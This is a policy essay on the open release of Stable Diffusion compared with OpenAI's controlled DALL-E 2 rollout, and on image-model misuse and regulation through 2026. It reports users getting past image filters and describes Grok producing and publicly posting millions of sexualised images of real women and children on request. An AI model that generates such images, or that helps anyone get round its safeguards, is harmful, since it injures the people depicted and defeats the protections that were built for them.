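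Eshoo wrote that Stability AI had taken "no discernable steps" against misuse, although the same letter mentions the licence and the filter. She argued more convincingly that users could easily circumvent the filter. She also quoted a message in which Mostaque told Discord users who wanted to make offensive pictures to "make it on your own GPUs [graphics chips] when the model is released". He may have meant mainly to keep such pictures off the company's servers, but the message shows that he expected users to make them and was willing to leave that choice to them.

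Export controls probably would not have helped with the harms described in the letter. By the time of the letter, the weights had been online for a month, and Mostaque had told Olson that developers in Russia had already replicated the model. Controls on foreign transfers also would not have stopped Americans from using it. They might have deterred a company from publishing its next model, but the government would have had to decide in advance which models were dangerous.

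Eshoo also suggested, citing press reports, that Stability AI had released the model to attract funding. Mostaque later told Sifted that his investors put no commercial pressure on him. That does not settle his motive at the time of release, but openness helped the company raise money. In the IO+ interview *AI software from Stability AI is genuinely 'open source'*, the company said it had attracted great interest from funders after the launch.

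Ryan Khurana answered Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Khurana, who had a stake in the outcome because he worked for the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the law should punish the people who misuse it, as it does with Photoshop, instead of restricting the tool beforehand. He added that the First Amendment protects a good deal of repugnant speech. He also cited benefits, noting that within two months developers had built many new products on Stability AI's filtered service, while others had rebuilt features of DALL-E 2 at much lower cost.

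The weak point in Khurana's reply is that it relied on laws to punish misuse, and most of those laws did not exist yet. Tiku (2022), in *AI can now create any image in seconds, bringing wonder and danger*, reported that California and Virginia had laws against distributing deepfakes but that there was no federal one. Farid thought California's laws were largely useless because victims had to prove intent to harm and could not pursue someone in another country. When a person makes pictures on a home computer, no company has a log that would help the police. Eshoo called the extent of the misuse "unknowable" for that reason, but her own proposal came too late for Stable Diffusion.

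### Whether OpenAI shared the responsibility

Farid told KQED that OpenAI's safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore", because only the least restricted model available counts. He was right about determined abusers with good graphics cards, but the filters still made a difference for OpenAI's users, who were making 2 million images a day by late September.

Stephen Casper, Phillip Christoffersen and Rui-Jie Yew, all at MIT, took the argument further and held OpenAI partly responsible for Stable Diffusion. They began by praising OpenAI's controls on DALL-E 2. Reddit users reported that they had tried to get pornography from it with prompts such as "transparent swimsuit", had failed, and were often banned. The researchers knew of no clear case in which anyone had made it produce particularly offensive content.

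In their view, however, OpenAI had controlled only its own copy of the technology. Unveiling DALL-E 2 proved that such a model was possible, which made it easier for others to find money for one, and OpenAI's paper about the method showed them how to build it. Neither Stability AI nor anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion had to accept OpenAI's content policy. Casper and colleagues thought that publishing the details had cancelled out OpenAI's other precautions, because a technology is as accessible as its least guarded version.

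They conceded that generators of offensive content were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and argued that a delay would have given lawmakers and safety researchers time to prepare. They therefore held Stability AI responsible for releasing a model with flimsy protections, and OpenAI for making a foreseeable imitation easier. They wanted regulators to concentrate on companies that do something first, since these are few and need large resources, while imitation is easier. They also proposed that developers limit what a model can do, restrict access to it and its methods, and show that its benefits outweigh its harms. They thought image generators failed this last test, because they saw no fundamental benefit beyond entertainment.

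That judgement of the benefits is too harsh, given that surgeons and filmmakers were already using DALL-E 2. The claim about its controls overstates how well they worked, at least outside sexual content. Tiku uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and made a realistic picture of protesters breaking down the gates of the White House. OpenAI's rules prohibited both.

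The history of Stable Diffusion also fits their argument only partly. In a statement on Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, Runway describes the model as a continuation of its earlier work on latent diffusion, whose research and code had come out the year before. So the central method was public before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Stability AI credited "insights" from DALL-E 2, but also from Google's Imagen and the work of its own developer Katherine Crowson.

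Stable Diffusion drew more directly on CLIP, the model linking images and captions that OpenAI had published in 2021. It uses a version of CLIP to interpret prompts, and a program based on CLIP selected the beautiful images for its training data. If OpenAI's openness helped its competitor, releasing CLIP probably helped more than publishing the DALL-E 2 paper.

Casper and colleagues also overstated OpenAI's silence about copycats. They wrote that its report on risks failed to mention copycats, apart from a cursory line about accelerating good and bad uses. In fact, OpenAI had warned in the system card that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest in the technology, but it went ahead with the announcement anyway.

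Part of their argument still holds after these corrections. Google gave the public no access to Imagen, and Stability AI still learned from it, so a developer that publishes its ideas cannot contain them by restricting the finished product. It is much less certain that silence about DALL-E 2 would have delayed Stable Diffusion by long, because the method and CLIP were already public and Stability AI had the computing power and the will to use them. OpenAI may have brought the open release forward somewhat, but Stability AI's decision to publish the weights with a removable filter mattered more.

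### Whether Stable Diffusion pushed OpenAI to open up

OpenAI removed its waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release and nine days after it again allowed uploads of real faces. The Algorithmic Bridge's *An OpenAI Story*, written about two weeks later, states that pressure from Stability AI prompted the decision, but gives no evidence beyond the sequence of events. VentureBeat more cautiously noted that the announcement came as start-ups were offering more accessible image generators.

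Stable Diffusion put commercial pressure on DALL-E 2. People could run Stable Diffusion at home for free or use it on DreamStudio for about 1.2 cents per prompt, compared with 13 cents for DALL-E 2, although a DALL-E 2 prompt returned four images. DALL-E 2's waitlist also gave customers a reason to go elsewhere, since they could get something similar the same day.

OpenAI gave a different reason in its announcement, saying that lessons from real use had improved its safety systems enough to make wider access possible. That may well be true, but OpenAI again gave no figures, so outsiders could not check why the systems were good enough in September rather than in July or December.

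The July invitations are better evidence for OpenAI's account. A month before Stable Diffusion came out, OpenAI had promised access to a million people, and open sign-up was an obvious next step. But OpenAI already had competition in July. Midjourney, an image generator with looser rules, had opened to the public in the middle of that month, days before the invitations. As early as the spring, Miles Brundage had told Vox that some colleagues were keen to release DALL-E 2 because rivals were catching up.

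According to the report *OpenAI removes the waitlist for DALL-E 2, allowing anyone to sign up*, OpenAI's slow release seemed intended to avoid the kind of controversy surrounding Stable Diffusion. That controversy cannot explain why OpenAI chose a slow release, because it made the choice in April, before Stable Diffusion's release in August. But it may have given OpenAI a reason to keep its content rules.

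The source closest to an inside view is Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which is summarised on Pedro Doria's wiki. According to the summary, OpenAI's product and safety staff disagreed over DALL-E 2. The product side argued that the company had to release systems both to learn about their harms and to stay relevant in a fast-moving industry. The safety side answered that a company with OpenAI's mission could not behave like a normal start-up. Mira Murati's compromise was to call the release a "low-key research preview". According to the summary, OpenAI also rushed out ChatGPT in autumn 2022 because of rumours that its competitor Anthropic was preparing a chatbot, but the summary does not connect Stable Diffusion with the end of the DALL-E 2 waitlist.

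OpenAI changed its schedule for one rival in November, so it could easily have done the same for another in September. Competition therefore probably affected when it ended the waitlist, though the July expansion suggests that it would have done so before long anyway. There is less sign that Stable Diffusion changed how OpenAI controlled DALL-E 2, since the company kept the weights private and the ban on public figures in place. OpenAI did publish the weights of Whisper, a speech transcription model, that September, and Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* (2022) mentions speculation that Stable Diffusion's reception had encouraged this. But a transcription model offers far less scope for abuse, so OpenAI could release its weights without giving up its reasons for keeping DALL-E 2 closed.

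## What misuse and policy since then show, late 2022 to 2026

Critics of Stable Diffusion correctly predicted in 2022 that people would use it to make sexual deepfakes. It took longer to become obvious that a company hosting a model on its own servers, though able to restrict misuse, can also allow it on an enormous scale.

### Abuse with downloaded models

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, examined open-weight models in a 2024 report. Its chapter *Societal Risks and Well-Being* singles out Stable Diffusion 1.5. People could use the model directly to make sexual images of children, and developers built altered versions into apps. NTIA concluded that most AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual sexual imagery comes from open models. It based this on published research and public comments, not its own count of images,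 and acknowledged that such harms are hard to estimate precisely.

NTIA also notes that the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 included known child abuse images. This was a serious failure by the people who assembled and used the data. Outsiders could discover the images because LAION had published its collection, but nobody outside OpenAI could search DALL-E 2's training data this way.

Newer figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online and works to remove it. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse (*Harm without limits*, 2026), 14% more than in 2024 (*Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse*, 2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the total includes those videos, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

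We can't conclude much from that fall. The foundation warns on its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also can't see what people keep on their own computers or share through encrypted networks. We therefore can't tell from its figures how much abuse material exists, or how much would exist without open models.

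Offenders' advice to each other is better evidence on cause. Internet Watch Foundation analysts have seen them warn against hosted systems, including xAI's chatbot Grok, because the operator might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such systems. Open models remain the "tool of choice" because they run privately and without restrictions. This suggests that logging deters some of the worst abusers, which OpenAI's figures from 2022 could not show. But the evidence comes from particular dark-web communities, and less careful people may behave differently.

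For deepfakes of adults, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) give the most detailed count in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They collected the records of every model variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open-weight model, and labelled 15,349 of them by hand. In all, they identified almost 35,000 variants made to depict real people, which users had downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 examined in detail, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

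Most of these variants use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a table of the model's original weights, *W*, unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. With *B* at 1,000 by 8 and *A* at 8 by 1,000, LoRA adjusts only 16,000. Hawkins and colleagues found that someone with a powerful home graphics card could make a deepfake model variant in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 pictures.

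Downloads don't measure the number of victims, because one variant can produce any number of pictures, or none that anybody shares. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons. Because Civitai bans sexual images of real people, they had to infer sexual purposes from tags and descriptions such as "sexy" or "porn". The study also excludes variants that people share privately, so its count is probably too low.

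The most suggestive finding about cause is that people began making deepfake variants at a faster rate after Flux came out in August 2024. This is consistent with better open models leading to more abuse. But LoRA was also becoming more popular around that time, and the study cannot compare this outcome with what would have happened if Flux had stayed closed.

### Misuse of hosted systems

Safeguards on hosted models have failed too. In early 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. NTIA attributes them to a closed model whose safety features people had circumvented. Two years later, users hardly needed to circumvent any safeguards to make similar images with Grok.

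On the social network X, users could reply to a photo and ask the public account of the chatbot Grok to change it. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted over 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

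New York Times reporters, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the research group AI Forensics each estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. The AI Forensics estimate is in *Grok Unleashed*, a report by Bouchaud.

| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
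| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |

The estimates are closer than they seem. Bouchaud's percentages imply that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41%. But none of the three estimates measured how many images showed a real person who had not consented.

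The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000 over eleven days. Chance variation in the sample alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the lower figure is appalling. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That wording treats the estimate as a minimum, and some images that met the group's broad definition may not meet a legal one.

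Hosting did not protect people here, because xAI could have blocked these requests but did not. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The connection to X made matters worse, since one system made and published the pictures. Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images in little more than a week. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, though videos and pictures aren't directly comparable.

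These totals still don't show that hosted systems do more harm than open ones. Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public, but nobody can count the images people make at home with Stable Diffusion.

### Changing the rules after release

Once the outcry began, xAI and X could change the rules for every user of Grok's account at once, which a publisher of weights cannot do. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. The following week, it said that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes.

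The changes were also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that afterward Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards, and that its app and website continued to make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

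Victims and regulators can also take legal action against a host. In July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok...*). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or a court order blocking access to X in Britain.

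So far this advantage has been mostly theoretical. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January and had reached no finding by its October update. According to Digital Policy Alert, it had also decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so it could investigate only X. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under EU law mentioned Grok.

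Stability AI had tried to tighten its controls much earlier, in November 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 with restrictions on what the model itself could produce. Users objected, and they could keep using an older version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues did their research more than two years later.

An open release still leaves one place to intervene: the few large websites where most people get models. Almost all the deepfake variants in *Deepfakes on Demand* were on Civitai, although they violated the site's terms. Removing them would make such models harder for casual users to find, but it would do little about people who already had copies, since LoRA files are small, easy to share and usable offline.

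### OpenAI's rules from DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI first enforced its ban on public figures more thoroughly, then abandoned it. With DALL-E 3, DALL-E 2's successor, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts and removed the names of public figures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* says the company's lists of blocked words drew on its work on DALL-E 2, so the 2022 release contributed to later safeguards.

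OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL-E images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before the US election of November 2024. That is more than 8,000 a day, so many people tried to make such pictures. We don't know how many meant to deceive and how many wanted a joke, or how many requests got through. The Decoder thought the effect was limited, because less restricted generators were widely available and Trump himself was using fake AI images in his campaign. OpenAI did not publish the number of violations alongside this estimate. In May 2022 it had published the violations it caught without the number of prompts it refused, and each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

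In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator that was part of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says that the company would no longer block images just because they showed adult public figures. It would still block some pictures of them, such as sexual or hateful ones, and public figures could opt out of appearing. OpenAI hoped the change would allow satire, education and political speech.

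Joanne Jang, DALL-E's product manager in 2022 and now a leader of OpenAI's work on model behavior, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Emad Mostaque had made much the same argument in defense of Stable Diffusion. Jang also wrote that companies tend to notice possible harms and overlook the everyday value lost to a ban. The opt-out list would also spare OpenAI from deciding who is important enough to protect.

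Jang is right that broad bans block harmless requests, as the refusals in 2022 showed. The opt-out is less convincing because it leaves people to prevent fakes of themselves, and they must first know that the list exists. It also does little for private people, whose faces usually reach the system through an uploaded photo, so they depend on the filters that apply to everyone.

The addendum also reports how often OpenAI's safeguards block acceptable requests, a figure OpenAI had left out in 2022. OpenAI tested the safeguards on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to break the rules. With filters on prompts and finished images, 4.5% of the conversations led to a forbidden picture, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When ChatGPT could also refuse, forbidden pictures fell to 2.9% of conversations, but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts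 meant to resemble ordinary use, wrong refusals were below 1%.

For Sora 2, a video generator released in September 2025, OpenAI returned to invitations and limits on uploads of real people. It also had a better way to check consent than in 2022, when it relied on the uploader's word that the person in a photo had agreed. People who wanted to appear in Sora videos recorded themselves from several angles and while speaking, and then controlled whether others could use their likeness, according to Michigan Public (2025).

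Dead people could not record themselves, and users made fake footage of Princess Diana, Malcolm X and many others. After complaints about videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI said that families "should ultimately have control" and could ask it to stop using a likeness. It was unclear whether each family would have to make its own request (Fortune, 2025). King's daughter called many of the videos "foolishness". The invitation-only release had not prevented this problem, which OpenAI could have foreseen because it had banned likenesses of public figures three years earlier.

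By April 2026 OpenAI was checking images at several stages. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes filters that check the request, a second AI model that checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and a check of the finished image. When OpenAI tested the system with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the generator made 685 such images. The prompt filters would have caught 529 of these and the image check 598. Together they would have caught 658, leaving 27, or 0.9% of the 3,112 prompts.

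Prompt filters alone would have missed 23% of the forbidden images in the test, so it helps to check the picture as well as the words. In the slower "thinking" mode, the generator made fewer forbidden images but the filters missed a larger share, so the final rate was almost the same. OpenAI wrote the prompts and an AI grader judged the results, which is reason for some caution about the numbers. Closing accounts still matters because a determined user can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 60% of the time.

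### Marginal risk

The argument over open weights increasingly concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older tools. NTIA took this approach from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. On this view, a critic who cites a deepfake made with Stable Diffusion as added harm from the release must also show that the person could not have made it as easily with Photoshop or a hosted generator.

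NTIA concluded that open models add to the risk of child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, because they produce such material quickly and in large amounts, while older methods took skill and time. It thought the open models of 2024 might not make the problem of political deepfakes much worse, since closed models could produce them too. In January 2024, someone had used a proprietary voice-cloning system to imitate President Biden and discourage people from voting. For disinformation more generally, researchers disagreed about whether cheaper production matters when the hard part is reaching an audience.

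These conclusions seem right to me only if one remembers that the baseline moves.

In August 2022, people could compare the risk of Stable Diffusion with that of Photoshop and the filtered DALL-E 2. Anyone can now download Stable Diffusion, so the next open image model adds less risk by comparison. Each release in a long series can pass this test of added risk even if the series as a whole does great harm. The same test should apply to hosted systems, and Grok would fail it. "Nudifying" tools already existed, but the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate told Conger and colleagues that they had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use.

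NTIA also describes benefits of open weights. Researchers can adapt a model to unusual data, artists and small companies can use advanced tools without paying for a closed model, and more people can test for bias. It does not quantify these benefits for comparison with the harms. *Deepfakes on Demand* offers a rough indication for image models. If the 2,000 deepfake variants it examined in detail came from the 15,349 variants labelled by hand, about 13% of that set were made to depict real people, and the rest had other purposes, including pornography of invented people.

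### How much time a closed release buys

Stable Diffusion's weights came out 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months. The 138-day gap is between two particular image models, which were only roughly comparable. Raschka's estimate uses general benchmark scores, which are a poor guide to how well a model fakes a photograph. The Internet Watch Foundation also puts the lag at "several months" and reports that experts expect it to shrink.

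A few months is long enough for a company to improve a filter or change a rule, as OpenAI did with faces in June 2022, but much too short for most legislatures to act. Casper and colleagues had hoped that a slower spread of image generators would let lawmakers prepare, but the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect only in December 2026, more than four years after Stable Diffusion's release. In February 2025, the British government announced a new offence of making or possessing AI models designed to produce child abuse images, but the bill containing it was still before Parliament in March 2026.
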